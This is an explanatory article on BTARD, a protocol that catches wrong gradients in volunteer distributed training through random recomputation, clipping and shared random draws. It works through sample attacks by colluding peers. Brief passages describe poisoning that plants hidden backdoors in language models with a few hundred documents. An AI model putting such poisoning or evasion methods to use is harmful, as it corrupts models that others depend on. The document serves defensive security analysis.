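# Randomized recomputation of peer gradients in volunteer all-reduce training

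## Volunteer all-reduce and the damage one wrong gradient can do

Randomized recomputation of peer gradients is a way to catch wrong contributions when strangers train one neural network together over the internet. At each step, a few randomly chosen participants repeat work that others claim to have done, and anyone whose results are wrong is removed from the run. The fullest protocol of this kind is BTARD (Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce), which Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022) describe in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*. They wrote it for small laboratories and independent researchers who cannot afford a computing cluster but could pool their machines, much as volunteers lend idle computers to scientific projects such as Folding@home.

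Until recently, large training runs of this sort admitted only approved participants. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* on a run that anyone with suitable hardware (at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs) could join or leave. It trained a language model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. The model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B, though the comparison is loose because the two models differ in data and training recipe. Covenant-72B did not use BTARD. Its participants exchanged pseudo-gradients (the change in weights after a peer has trained alone for several steps) through cloud storage, and a scoring system selected which ones to use. The run still shows that training with unvetted participants now happens at a serious scale, and that such training needs a way to handle bad contributions.

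### One training step, shared among peers

A neural network is, for present purposes, a long list of numbers called weights. Write d for the length of the list. To train the network, a computer takes a small set of examples, the batch, and measures how badly the network does on them. That measure is the loss. The computer then works out the gradient, a vector with one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight grows. Moving every weight a little way against its entry lowers the loss:

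new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the step size. The gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset, and a larger batch makes the estimate less noisy. Attackers can hide wrong gradients in this noise.

In data-parallel training, each of n peers (a peer is one participant's machine, or a group of machines acting as one) holds a complete copy of the weights. Each peer draws its own batch and computes a gradient. The peers then average their gradients and all apply the same update, so their copies stay identical. If sixteen peers process eight images each, the average is the gradient of a batch of 128. The drawback is that every participant needs enough memory for the full model and the optimizer's working state, as Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) point out in *Incentivised Orchestrated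 Training Architecture (IOTA)*.

The simplest way to average the peers' gradients is to use a central computer, the parameter server, which receives n vectors of length d and sends n vectors back. With a billion weights at four bytes each and a hundred peers, the server receives 400 gigabytes and sends another 400 at every step. The server's owner also keeps control of the run, which *Giskard* (2026), a paper on robust and private aggregation, considers a governance problem.

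All-reduce procedures let peers average their vectors without a server, and BTARD builds on a version called butterfly all-reduce. With four peers, A, B, C and D, each peer cuts its gradient into quarters. A collects everyone's first quarter, B the second, C the third and D the fourth. Each peer averages the four pieces it collected and sends the averaged quarter to the other three. Every peer then joins the four averaged quarters into a full averaged gradient.

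In the first round, a peer sends three of its quarters, or 3d/4 numbers. In the second, it sends its averaged quarter to the three other peers, which is another 3d/4. The total is 1.5d. For n peers it is 2d(n − 1)/n, which stays below 2d however many peers join, so each peer transfers O(d) data. In the example with a billion weights, each of the hundred peers would send just under 8 gigabytes per step. Gorbunov and colleagues also chose this version because the pieces do not overlap, so if one averaged piece is wrong, exactly one peer was responsible for averaging it.

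### How one peer can put the average anywhere

Suppose the model has only four weights, so each quarter is a single number. The table shows the gradients four honest peers would send, then what happens when D sends something else.

| | Weight 1 (A averages) | Weight 2 (B averages) | Weight 3 (C averages) | Weight 4 (D averages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's gradient | 1 | 4 | 0 | −3 |
| B's gradient | 2 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
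| C's gradient | 3 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| D's true gradient | 2 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Average, all honest | 2 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| D's false gradient | −14 | −28 | 0 | 14 |
| Average with D's false gradient | −2 | −4 | 0 | 2 |

D has reversed the average gradient, so all four peers, three of them honest, now take a step that raises the loss. To calculate what to send, D multiplied the average it wanted by four and subtracted the sum of the other three peers' gradients. For the first weight, that is 4 × (−2) − 6 = −14.

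In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove that if peers combine their vectors by any weighted sum with non-zero coefficients, a single bad participant can make the result equal any vector U it chooses. For a plain average over n peers, it sends nU minus the sum of the others' vectors. Adding honest peers only forces the attacker to send a larger vector, and plain averaging does not limit the size. An attacker who cannot see the others' gradients will miss the exact target, but can still dominate the average with a large enough vector.

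Such a participant is usually called Byzantine, after an old problem in distributed computing. The term covers both malicious peers and faulty ones, such as a peer whose overheating graphics card returns garbage. Here, "attacker" means any peer that departs from the protocol, for whatever reason. The number of attackers is b, and their share is δ = b/n.

### Small pushes that add up

D's −14 stands out next to 1, 2 and 3, and the obvious defence is to limit the influence of outliers. Many proposed averaging rules do this. One takes the median of each coordinate. Blanchard and colleagues' Krum selects the vector closest to its neighbours. BTARD uses CenteredClip, which restricts how far any one vector can pull the result.

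These rules stop the crude attack but have much more trouble with a patient attacker. Honest gradients differ because every peer draws a different batch, so a false gradient can sit within the normal spread and still be biased in the attacker's favor. Suppose there are a hundred peers and a weight whose true gradient is 0, with honest estimates scattered around it with a standard deviation of 1. Twenty of the peers are attackers, and they all send −1. That value is not suspicious, because about a third of honest estimates lie further from 0. The plain average shifts by −0.2 per step. Over 400 steps, the shifts add up to −80, while the honest noise, which mostly cancels, adds up to about 2 in either direction, before either figure is multiplied by the learning rate. Taking the median is worse in this example, because the twenty false values all fall below the honest median and shift the overall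 median by about −0.32 per step.

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) turned this into a practical attack in *A Little Is Enough*. With 20% of the workers corrupt, they cut the accuracy of an image classifier by 50%, and every defence that existed at the time failed to stop the false gradients. They could also plant hidden behaviours in a model without reducing its ordinary accuracy, so a normal loss curve doesn't prove that nobody has tampered with the run.

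Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), who invented CenteredClip, prove in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that no rule can close the gap if it ignores which peer sent what in earlier steps. This includes the median and Krum. For every such rule, there is an easy training problem, with a single smooth valley, on which the error stays at least on the order of δσ²/μ however long training lasts. Here μ measures how sharply the valley curves, and σ² is the variance of the honest gradient noise. The minimum error grows with σ² because bad gradients are harder to tell apart from noisier honest ones.

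Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is to have each worker send a running average of its recent gradients. Averaging shrinks honest noise but preserves a steady malicious push, which makes the push easier to detect. This helps, but attackers can adapt to it. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) describes an attack on CenteredClip that adds perturbations at right angles to the honest update and keeps them aligned from step to step, so that they accumulate while each one remains hard to detect.

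With CenteredClip, b attackers among n peers can together shift the result by up to τ·b/n per step, where τ is the clipping radius, the distance beyond which the rule limits a vector's influence. This bounds the harm in any one step, but the total harm over a run is unbounded unless something makes the attackers stop.

### Recomputing a random few

Someone has to recompute a gradient to find out whether it is wrong, because comparing it with others can only show that it is unusual. Blanchard and colleagues considered having every process repeat the work but dismissed the idea, since it would defeat the purpose of sharing the work out. Random recomputation repeats only a small sample. The training data are public, and a public batch seed determines which examples each peer must use at each step, so any peer can reproduce any other peer's gradient. Peers first publish a hash of their gradients,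 which binds them to what they computed. A shared random draw then picks a few validators and assigns each a target whose gradient it must recompute. If the results don't match, the validator publicly accuses the target, all peers repeat the computation, and they ban the accuser or the accused, whichever was wrong. An attacker who needs thousands of small pushes therefore risks a check on each one. In their conference slides, Gorbunov and colleagues use clipping to deal with large perturbations and recomputation to deal with a series of small ones.

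The idea is older than deep learning. SETI@home used hundreds of thousands of home computers to search radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, and its managers caught some volunteers claiming credit for unfinished tasks to climb the contributor rankings. Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* compared two defenses against such cheating. Voting gives every task to at least two volunteers and waits for matching results, which at least doubles the work. Spot-checking redoes a random fraction of tasks, then removes anyone caught cheating and blacklists them where possible. Sarmenta found that spot-checking worked better when more than roughly 5% of volunteers were saboteurs and the project could tolerate an error rate of around 1%.

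Cheating is harder to undo and to check for in training than in Sarmenta's system. Sarmenta's tasks were independent, so the project could discard everything a cheat had submitted and have it redone. By the time peers catch a false gradient, it has already changed the weights from which they compute every later gradient. Undoing it would mean going back to an earlier copy of the model, so BTARD relies on clipping to keep the damage small until it bans the cheat. Sarmenta's system also had a central master that assigned the tasks and checked the results, whereas in volunteer all-reduce the checkers come from the same pool of volunteers as the cheats.

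### What the attackers can and cannot do

Gorbunov and colleagues assume that attackers may break any rule of the protocol and coordinate perfectly. The attackers know everything, including the honest peers' gradients, except the honest peers' private keys and the secret inputs to the random draw while it is in progress. They therefore cannot sign a message in an honest peer's name or tell in advance which steps will be safe to cheat on.

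Attackers can also do harm without sending a false gradient. In butterfly all-reduce, each peer averages one piece of the vector for the others and can return a wrong average. Attackers can corrupt only the fraction b/n of the coordinates that they handle, but they can change those coordinates by more than clipping would allow. A peer can also accuse an innocent peer or withhold data it is supposed to send. BTARD needs separate rules against each of these attacks.

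The protocol assumes that attackers make up fewer than half of the peers, but this does not guarantee that every part works equally well up to that limit. The CenteredClip error bound that Gorbunov and colleagues take from Karimireddy and colleagues applies when attackers are at most a tenth of the peers.

The set of attackers must also stay the same throughout the run for banning to work. If a different group of peers could turn bad at each step, a peer's record would not help predict its future behavior, and Karimireddy and colleagues show that no algorithm could then converge to the right answer. An attacker who returns under a new name after each ban creates nearly the same situation.

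Finally, every peer must have access to the whole training dataset, because a validator cannot repeat a calculation on examples it doesn't have. This assumption excludes hospitals training on their own patient records and phones training on their owners' messages, but it fits language models trained on public web text quite well.

### A correct gradient on poisoned data

Recomputation tests whether a peer did the prescribed calculation. It does not inspect the examples that went into it.

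An attacker can compute its gradient on false labels, for example by labeling every picture of a cat as a truck. A BTARD validator can detect this like any other wrong gradient. The batch seed determines the examples, and their labels are in the public dataset, so a validator who repeats the calculation gets a different vector. Gorbunov and colleagues test label flipping among other attacks.

If an attacker tampers with the public dataset before the run begins, honest peers will compute correct gradients on the bad examples and pass every check. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) shows how to construct training examples that produce something close to a chosen malicious gradient. Poisoning as little as 1% of the examples reduced an image classifier to random guessing. However, the attacker in that paper knows the current weights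 and crafts new poisoned examples at every step, which isn't possible when the dataset is fixed in advance.

Poisoned data that is fixed in advance is the more realistic worry. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a chosen trigger, in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number needed hardly changed with the size of the model or dataset. In a web-scale collection, 250 documents are a tiny fraction, and an outsider might get them in without joining the training run. Defences such as filtering the data beforehand exist, but Bouaziz and colleagues note that they rest on strong assumptions, such as the trainer already having a clean dataset to compare against.

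## One checked training step in BTARD, from batch seed to ban

To check a peer's calculation by repeating it, a validator needs every input and a record of the peer's answer. Most of BTARD's rules exist to produce that record. The rest deal with peers who average badly, accuse each other falsely or fail to send data. Suppose a run has sixteen peers, and peer 5, an attacker, sends a false gradient at the first step. Validators skip one gradient of their own to do their checking, but the first step has no validators, so all sixteen peers send a gradient.

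### The seed and the first hashes

Every peer begins with the same weights and its own public batch seed, which it feeds into a random number generator to pick its training examples. After the first step, a peer's seed is a hash of the latest shared random draw combined with the peer's number. Each peer therefore gets a different batch and cannot choose it. If peers could choose, peer 5 could search through thousands of batches for one whose correct gradient pushed the model the wrong way, and recomputing that gradient would reveal no error.

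Peer 5 ignores its batch and makes up a gradient. Like every other peer, it splits its gradient vector into sixteen parts, hashes each part and broadcasts the sixteen hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of data. The same data always give the same hash, and nobody has a practical way to find different data with a matching hash. The peers exchange the parts only after all the hashes have been broadcast. Everyone's first part goes to peer 1, everyone's second part to peer 2, and so on.

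The hashes prevent peer 5 from swapping its false gradient for the correct one if the random draw later assigns it a validator. Peer 5 also has to send each recipient the part it hashed, because the recipient hashes what arrives and compares the two hashes. The hashes don't keep an honest peer's gradient secret, since anyone with the seed and a graphics card can compute it.

Peers sign their broadcasts and relay them to one another, so all honest peers end up with the same messages. If a peer signs two different hashes for the same part, the signed hashes prove its misconduct to everyone, and they all ban it.

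### Averaging with CenteredClip

Peer 9 now holds sixteen versions of the ninth part and has to combine them. It is the aggregator for that part, and it uses CenteredClip instead of a plain average. It starts from some central vector v and measures the difference between v and each vector xᵢ it received. It shortens any difference longer than the clipping radius τ to length τ, then moves v by the average of the results:

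new v = v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

The bars ‖ ‖ stand for the length of a vector. The aggregator repeats this until v stops moving, which happens when the shortened differences cancel out:

Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖) = 0

With a very large τ, nothing gets shortened and the result is the ordinary mean. As τ shrinks towards zero, the result approaches the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors.

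Suppose each part is a single number and τ is 4. The fifteen honest values for the ninth part average 2 and are close enough together that CenteredClip clips none of them. To turn the average into −2, peer 5 sends −62, which would succeed if peer 9 took a plain average. Peer 9 instead starts from v = 2. Peer 5's difference is −64, which CenteredClip shortens to −4. The honest differences cancel, so v moves by −4/16, to 1.75. Further passes bring v to 1.73, where it stays, so the attack moves the result by about 0.27 instead of 4.

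The first pass moves v by 4 × 1/16 = 0.25, which equals the τ·b/n limit that Gorbunov and colleagues give. If the aggregator continues until v converges, and no honest vector is far enough away to be clipped, the limit is τ·b/(n − b), because only the honest peers pull v back. The difference is small with one attacker in sixteen, but with seven the limit rises from 0.44τ to 0.78τ.

Neither formula is reliable when τ is small enough to clip honest vectors too. CenteredClip then behaves much like a median, and the twenty patient attackers in the earlier hundred-peer example would still shift it by about 0.32 standard deviations, even as τ·b/n approached zero. The limit also applies to each part separately, so attackers who push equally hard on all sixteen parts can move the whole gradient four times as far as they can move one part, because the length of the whole is the square root of the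 sum of the parts' squared lengths.

The original version of CenteredClip was less thorough. Karimireddy and colleagues start from the previous step's result and make a single pass by default, which they found was often enough. They also prove a bound on the squared error after l passes:

expected squared error ≤ 3 · (9.7δ)ˡ · (expected squared error at the start) + 4000 · δρ²

Here ρ² limits the average squared distance between two honest vectors. The first term shrinks with every pass if at most a tenth of the peers are attackers. The second term stays the same however many passes are run. It equals 400ρ² when a tenth of the peers attack, which is far too loose to predict how well the rule works in practice. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants.

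BTARD's aggregators iterate until v converges because the next check works only on the converged value. Gorbunov and colleagues also found that stopping early could noticeably lower the final model's quality.

### Checking the average from a random angle

Peer 9 broadcasts a hash of its result and sends the result to everyone. The recipients check the result against the hash. This prevents peer 9 from sending different averages to different peers, which would make their copies of the model drift apart. It also commits peer 9 to its result before anyone knows how the others will test it.

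BTARD has the peers check aggregators by comparing single numbers. A peer would need all sixteen versions of the ninth part to check the aggregated ninth part directly. Checking every aggregator this way would require everyone's full gradient, which would eliminate the reduction in communication from butterfly all-reduce.

Once all the results are fixed, the peers make their shared random draw and expand it into a random direction z, a vector of length 1. Each peer takes the difference between its own part gᵢ and the returned average ĝ, clips it as the aggregator should have done, and broadcasts its inner product with z. (To get the inner product of two vectors, multiply them entry by entry and add up the products.)

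sᵢ = ⟨z, (gᵢ − ĝ) · min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − ĝ‖)⟩

If peer 9 averaged correctly, the clipped differences add up to zero, and so do their sixteen inner products with z, for any z. If it averaged wrongly, the differences add up to a nonzero vector, and the inner products add up to zero only if z is exactly perpendicular to that vector, which has probability zero for a random direction. An aggregator who knew z in advance could design an error perpendicular to it, so the aggregator has to publish its hash before z is drawn.

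The probability is zero only in exact arithmetic. Computers round, so a working system has to accept sums that are close to zero. The margin has to be tight because a random direction in p dimensions typically picks up only about 1/√p of a vector's length. If a part has a million entries, the test measures only about a thousandth of the error.

Peer 5's false part passes this test. In the one-number example, z can only be 1 or −1. If z is 1, the fifteen honest peers publish differences that add up to 4, peer 5 publishes −4, and the total is zero. The test only checks whether an aggregator combined its inputs properly, so it can't detect wrong inputs.

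### Lying about the inner products

A dishonest aggregator needs accomplices to publish false numbers that bring the total back to zero. To make this harder, every peer also broadcasts the length of its difference from the average, and the aggregator checks this length and the peer's other published number against the part it received. The length alone would not be enough, since many vectors lie at the same distance from the average. An honest aggregator will report any false number about its part, so attackers can lie safely only about parts that one of them averages.

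Suppose peer 9 is also an attacker, and consider the ninth part at another step, again with a τ of 4. Peers 5 and 9 both have a true value of 2, and the fourteen honest values also average 2. The correct result is 2, but peer 9 returns 1.5. The honest peers publish differences that add up to 14 × 0.5 = 7. Peers 5 and 9 should each publish 0.5, which would bring the total to 8 and expose the fraud. Instead, they each publish −3.5, which brings the total to zero. Only peer 9 could dispute peer 5's number, and it does not.

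If an honest validator then recomputes peer 5's gradient, it finds that the true value is 2. The returned average is 1.5, so peer 5 should have published 0.5. The validator accuses peer 5, and the other peers ban it once they confirm the result. They also ban peer 9 because it approved a number it could see was false.

Peer 5 could have made −3.5 the correct difference by committing to a value of −2. If both attackers had done that, 1.5 would have been the correct CenteredClip result. But their hashes would then be of false gradients, which a validator would catch. Gorbunov and colleagues prove more generally that if every attacker's hashes and published numbers would match a recomputation, the average must be correct. So if an aggregator lies, at least one attacker can be caught, but only if an honest validator happens to draw that attacker.

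### When most peers are far from the average

Clipping does not limit the error in a false average, so colluders could do a lot of damage in any step where they avoid an honest validator. BTARD's Verification 3 limits this damage. Each peer reports whether its own part lies further than a threshold, Δ_max, from the average it received. If more than half of them say yes, the peers rerun that aggregation together and ban whoever cheated. Attackers can't trigger a rerun by false reports alone if they are fewer than half of the participating peers.

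In the theory, the threshold depends on the noise in honest gradients:

Δ_max = (1 + √3) · √2 · σ/√(n − m) ≈ 3.9 · σ/√(n − m)

The n − m peers who are not validating each average one part, and σ/√(n − m) limits the typical noise in one honest part. The threshold is a little under four times this limit. A dishonest aggregator can do harm while staying below the threshold. Even if attackers make up at most a tenth of the active peers, the expected squared error in the part can reach about 42 times the noise variance.

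Honest peers may also set off the check by chance. Gorbunov and colleagues show that when at least 170 peers are active and all follow the rules, the probability of a false alarm is at most about 3/(n − m) per step, or 1.5% with 200 active peers. They give no such bound for a run with sixteen. The result also assumes that very large gradient noise is rare, which they consider unrealistic for some language models, including BERT. For such cases, they analyse a variant of BTARD with additional gradient clipping.

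Verification 3 is important to the convergence proofs. To set τ by the theory, peers would have to know how many attackers are cheating at the current step. Gorbunov and colleagues first assume that peers know this number, but admit that this is unrealistic. When the number is unknown, their proof sets τ to infinity, so the aggregators compute a plain average and only Verification 3 limits the damage until the bans take effect. Their experiments use finite values of τ, so that proof does not cover exactly the protocol they ran.

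### From the update to the ban

Peer 5's original false gradient has passed every test so far. It matched its hashes, the aggregators clipped it correctly, and the inner products added up to zero. The peers join the sixteen averaged parts and update their weights. BTARD never reverses this update, including any harm peer 5 caused.

Suppose the shared draw that gave the peers their random direction also makes peer 12 the step's only validator, with peer 5 as its target. During the second step, peer 12 computes the gradient that peer 5 should have sent in the first step instead of computing its own. It uses the weights from the start of the first step and finds the right batch from peer 5's seed. It then splits the gradient into sixteen parts and hashes them. The hashes don't match the ones peer 5 broadcast, so peer 12 publishes an accusation.

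All the other peers now repeat the calculation. They need no vote and no judge, because each can compare its own result with the same signed hashes, lengths and inner products. They then ban peer 5 or, if it turns out to be innocent, peer 12. Gorbunov and colleagues cite the Code of Hammurabi as a precedent for punishing a false accuser. The rule also stops attackers from using accusations to waste everyone's time, since each false one costs them a peer. (Two honest machines can get slightly different numbers from the same calculation, which complicates any comparison of hashes.)

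The ban takes effect after a delay. While peer 12 checks the first step, peer 5 takes part in the second and can send another false gradient. From the third step onwards, the other peers exclude peer 5.

If the draw had picked another target, validators would never have caught peer 5's first false gradient, because they check only the step just finished.

### Removing a peer without proof

A peer can prove an accusation only when the evidence is public. If a peer fails to broadcast its hashes, everyone can see that and ban it at once. But if peer 5 sends peer 9 nothing, or sends a part that doesn't match its hash, only peer 9 knows, and peer 5 can claim that it sent the right data. If peer 9 could ban peer 5 without proof, attackers could remove honest peers the same way.

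BTARD allows peer 9 to remove peer 5 without proof, on condition that peer 9 leaves too. An attacker who uses this against an honest peer removes one peer from each side. The attackers' share goes from b/n to (b − 1)/(n − 2), and this is smaller whenever attackers are in the minority:

(b − 1)/(n − 2) < b/n

n(b − 1) < b(n − 2)

2b < n

With seven attackers among sixteen peers, the attackers' share starts at 43.8%. One exchange leaves six among fourteen, or 42.9%, and the next leaves five among twelve, or 41.7%. After seven exchanges, no attackers remain. If attackers started with a majority, each exchange would raise their share instead. For example, one exchange would take them from nine among sixteen, or 56.3%, to eight among fourteen, or 57.1%.

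So a minority can't take control this way, but it can still remove most of the run's computing power. After those seven exchanges, only two of the nine honest peers are left. Attackers who only want to stop the training may find the exchanges worthwhile.

The argument also assumes that honest peers never remove each other. BTARD treats a failure to send data before a deadline as a violation, and an honest peer on a home internet connection could miss a deadline by accident. If another honest peer then removed it, both would leave, and seven attackers among sixteen peers would become seven among fourteen, so honest peers would no longer be a majority. A real deployment would need deadlines long enough to make such mistakes rare.

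Peers can receive messages in different orders, which could lead them to disagree about whom to ban. To prevent this, they collect all accusations and removal requests during a step, sort them by a common rule and process them at the end, accusations first. Once a peer is banned, the others ignore any remaining message that involves it, so an attacker can't remove several honest peers at once by naming them all.

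### Why everyone needs the data

If the training data were private, peers could not recompute each other's gradients. They would have to judge a gradient by its values alone, and no method can do that reliably when honest peers' data differ.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves a lower bound on the error. Let ζ² be an upper bound on the average squared distance between an honest peer's expected gradient and the average of all the honest ones. For any training algorithm, there are honest peers with simple, single-valley losses for which the final loss exceeds the minimum by at least on the order of δζ²/μ, even with more data or longer training. Here μ again measures how sharply the valley curves.

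Suppose ten peers train a model with one weight, x, and each peer's private data give it the loss (x − aᵢ)²/2. For nine of them, aᵢ is 0. The tenth sends gradients that fit an aᵢ of 10. If the tenth peer is honest and has unusual data, the best weight for the group is 1. If it is an attacker, the best weight for the honest peers is 0. The algorithm receives the same messages in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which is at least 0.5 from the best weight in at least one case.

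When all peers draw their batches from one public dataset, honest gradients differ only through sampling noise, so ζ is zero and the lower bound disappears. Batch seeds also determine the one correct gradient for each peer at every step.

In an attack called mimic, the attackers all copy the updates of one honest peer, which gives that peer's data too much weight. No filter can identify the copies by their appearance, because each is identical to an honest update. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this attack on handwritten digits with five attackers among 25 peers. With the Krum rule, accuracy was about 90% when all peers had similar data and 37% when each had different digits. With CenteredClip, it was about 93% and 92% in the same two cases. In BTARD, a validator would catch a copied gradient like any other false one, since the copier's own batch should have produced a different vector.

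The lower bound has an exception for models large enough to fit every honest peer's data at once. As such a model approaches a perfect fit, the honest gradients shrink towards zero and disagree less, which makes malicious gradients harder to hide among them. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the right answer even on private data, if the attackers are few enough given how much the honest gradients disagree. A robust averaging rule could therefore work without public data, but a BTARD validator still couldn't recompute a peer's gradient without the examples.

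## Drawing validators that attackers cannot predict or steer

When peer 5 sent its false gradient, it did not know that peer 12 would check it. If the peers had drawn the validator and its target before anyone published a hash, peer 5 would have sent a correct gradient at that step and a false one at the next. With seven attackers and one validator per step, at least six could cheat at every step without ever being caught, because a validator checks only the peer assigned to it.

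BTARD therefore holds the draw after the peers have sent their hashes. The peers can announce the result because peer 5 can no longer change what it hashed. IOTA, a training network that rewards participants for their work, relies on secrecy instead. Its validators rerun part of the training of randomly assigned participants while they work, and Quinque and colleagues stress that participants don't know when they are being monitored. A participant who found out could behave well until the monitoring ended.

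### Making a random number together

If one peer picked the random number, everyone else would have to trust it. In BTARD, all the peers contribute, using an extension of Manuel Blum's 1983 method for two people to toss a coin over the telephone. Gorbunov and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Each peer i picks a secret random string xᵢ and a second, large random string called a salt.
2. It broadcasts the hash h(i, xᵢ, saltᵢ), where i is its public identifier.
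3. Once all the hashes have arrived, each peer reveals its string and salt.
4. The peers check what they receive against the hashes. If someone reveals the wrong values or nothing at all, the others ban that peer and start again with new strings.
5. If everything matches, they combine the strings by XOR, which gives a 1 wherever an odd number of strings have a 1, and a 0 elsewhere.

Here is a draw with three peers and four-bit strings:

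| | String |
|---|---|
| Peer A | 1011 |
| Peer B | 0110 |
| Peer C | 1100 |
| Result | 0001 |

Whatever strings B and C choose, each possible result corresponds to exactly one string from A. If A picks its string at random and the others choose theirs without knowing it, the result is also random. One honest peer is therefore enough to keep the others from predicting the result when they commit to their strings.

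Without the hashes, C could wait for the other two strings, which combine to 1101. If it wanted the result to be 0111, it would send 1010.

The salt prevents C from working out A's string from its hash. There are only sixteen four-bit strings, so without a salt C could hash all of them and see which one matched. Real strings are longer, but with a large salt the protection doesn't depend on their length.

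The identifier prevents copying. Without it, C could broadcast A's hash as its own, wait for A to reveal, and then repeat A's string and salt. The two identical strings would cancel out, leaving B's string as the result. If B were C's ally, both would know the result from the start. A minority of attackers couldn't cancel every honest string this way, because each copy cancels only one, but including the identifier prevents any such copying with almost no overhead.

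The peers feed the result into the same random number generator, which picks m validators and a different target for each.

### Attackers who know the targets too early

The peers also need a random number for the direction z, which they use to check the aggregators. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest using one draw for both purposes to reduce the time peers spend waiting for each other, and the shorter version of their algorithm does this. But peers can't publish their inner products until they know z, so with a shared draw they also know who the targets are before they publish.

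This gives a dishonest aggregator a way to cheat without being caught. In the earlier example, peers 5 and 9 are the attackers, τ is 4, every true value averages 2 and peer 9 aggregates the ninth part. If peer 9 instead returns 1.75 and z is 1, the fourteen honest peers publish differences that add up to 3.5. One attacker can publish its true difference, 0.25, while the other publishes −3.75, which brings the total to zero. If the draw makes one attacker the target, the other publishes the false number. The validator recomputes only the target's gradient and published numbers, which are all correct.

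The error is half as large as in the earlier example, and Verification 3 still limits it, but with one validator per step the attackers can repeat it without risking a ban. The proof that a lying aggregator puts at least one attacker at risk holds only if attackers publish their numbers before they know whom the validators will check.

The formal version of the algorithm picks the validators after the peers have published their inner products. A run could follow that order by holding a second draw. Peers could broadcast the hashes for both draws together and reveal the second set of strings later, so the second draw would add one round of messages.

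### Going silent after seeing the result

The last peer to reveal its string sees the result before anyone else. In the three-peer example, C can wait for A and B, calculate 0001 and then decide whether to reveal its own string. If 0001 would assign an honest validator to one of C's allies, C can withhold its string and force another draw. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) calls this hitting the reset button. *Randomness beacons in theory and practice* (Bonneau, 2025) describes every protocol for producing shared random numbers as essentially a patch for this attack.

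*Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) uses one such patch, randomizing the order in which participants reveal. An attacker then can't count on revealing last, but if seven of sixteen peers are attackers, one of them would still reveal last in about 44% of draws.

BTARD already prevents a worse version of the attack by having everyone start again with new strings when any are missing. If the peers instead left out the missing strings, seven attackers could wait for all the honest peers to reveal theirs, compute the result for each of the 128 ways to reveal or withhold their own, and pick the one they liked best. With new strings, they can't see in advance what result they will get by withholding.

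When at least half of the participants are attackers, no protocol of this kind can remove the advantage entirely. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, first proves this for two parties, A and B, who exchange messages for r rounds to agree on a random bit. At every point, each party has a fallback bit, which it would output if the other went silent. The two fallback bits start out independent, so if both are fair they match half the time, but by the end they always match. Along the way, one party's fallback bit must become a better guide to the final result than the other's. That party can quit immediately if its bit is not the one it wants, or one message later if it is. Cleve shows that at least one strategy of quitting early moves the probability of the other party's output at least 1/(8r + 2) away from one half, which is about 1.2 percentage points for ten rounds.

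Cleve extends the result to larger groups by splitting them into two halves and treating each half as one party. More rounds can reduce the bias. Cleve also describes a protocol in which the parties toss r coins and take the majority. A party that quits can change the balance by only one toss, so the bias is at most on the order of 1/√r.

BTARD assumes that attackers are in the minority, so Cleve's limit doesn't apply. Gorbunov and colleagues note that groups with an honest majority can use protocols with almost no bias. BTARD uses a simpler protocol, in which even a single attacker can force a new draw, and relies on bans to discourage this.

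### What a redraw costs the attackers

Banning peers who abort does not fully eliminate the bias, although Gorbunov and colleagues say it does. Attackers can still bias the result, but they lose a peer each time they abort. Suppose the peers toss a coin and the attackers want heads. If one attacker is willing to go silent on tails and force another toss, the probability of heads rises from 50% to 75%. If the attackers have seven peers and all are willing to do this, it rises to 99.6%, but they may lose all seven.

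Attackers often lose more than they gain by aborting a draw to avoid a validator. With one validator, a draw can expose only one attacker for sending a false gradient. If an attacker aborts, the other peers ban it, so the attackers still lose a peer, and the next draw may expose another. Accepting the result is better for the exposed attacker, because BTARD lets it take part in one more step before the ban takes effect.

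With two validators, a draw can expose two attackers at once. If all seven attackers among sixteen peers have sent false gradients, this happens in about 7% of draws. One of the two can abort the draw. The attackers lose that peer, and a new draw exposes an average of about 0.5 more, so they lose about 1.5 peers instead of two. Aborting helps the attackers when the original draw would expose more of them than the one peer lost by aborting plus the number they expect to lose in the new draw.

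Attackers who cover for each other have more to gain from aborting. Suppose the peers hold a separate draw for validators after publishing their inner products, and the result would expose peer 5 for lying about a part that peer 9 averaged. The others would then ban both. If peer 9 aborts first, the others ban only peer 9 at that point, and peer 5 has a 1 in 15 chance of being the target in the next draw. The attackers then lose 1.07 peers on average instead of two. So a separate draw would fix the problem with the inner products but make aborting more attractive.

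Attackers could also abort to get new batch seeds, but each attempt would get a peer banned, so they couldn't try many times. The ban acts like a deposit that a peer forfeits by going silent, and how well it deters attackers depends on how hard it is for them to get another identity.

### Volunteers who lose their connection

An honest peer that loses its connection after sending its hash looks the same as an attacker who aborts. Bonneau lists having to punish innocent failures as a drawback of any protocol that relies on penalties.

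Even rare failures add up because there is a draw at every step. Suppose an honest peer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing its connection between sending its hash and revealing its string. Over 25,000 steps, it has about a 22% chance of failing at least once. A run with nine honest peers and seven attackers would lose about two of the honest peers, and would no longer have an honest majority. Forgiving each peer's first failure would help the honest peers, but it would also let each attacker force one redraw without penalty.

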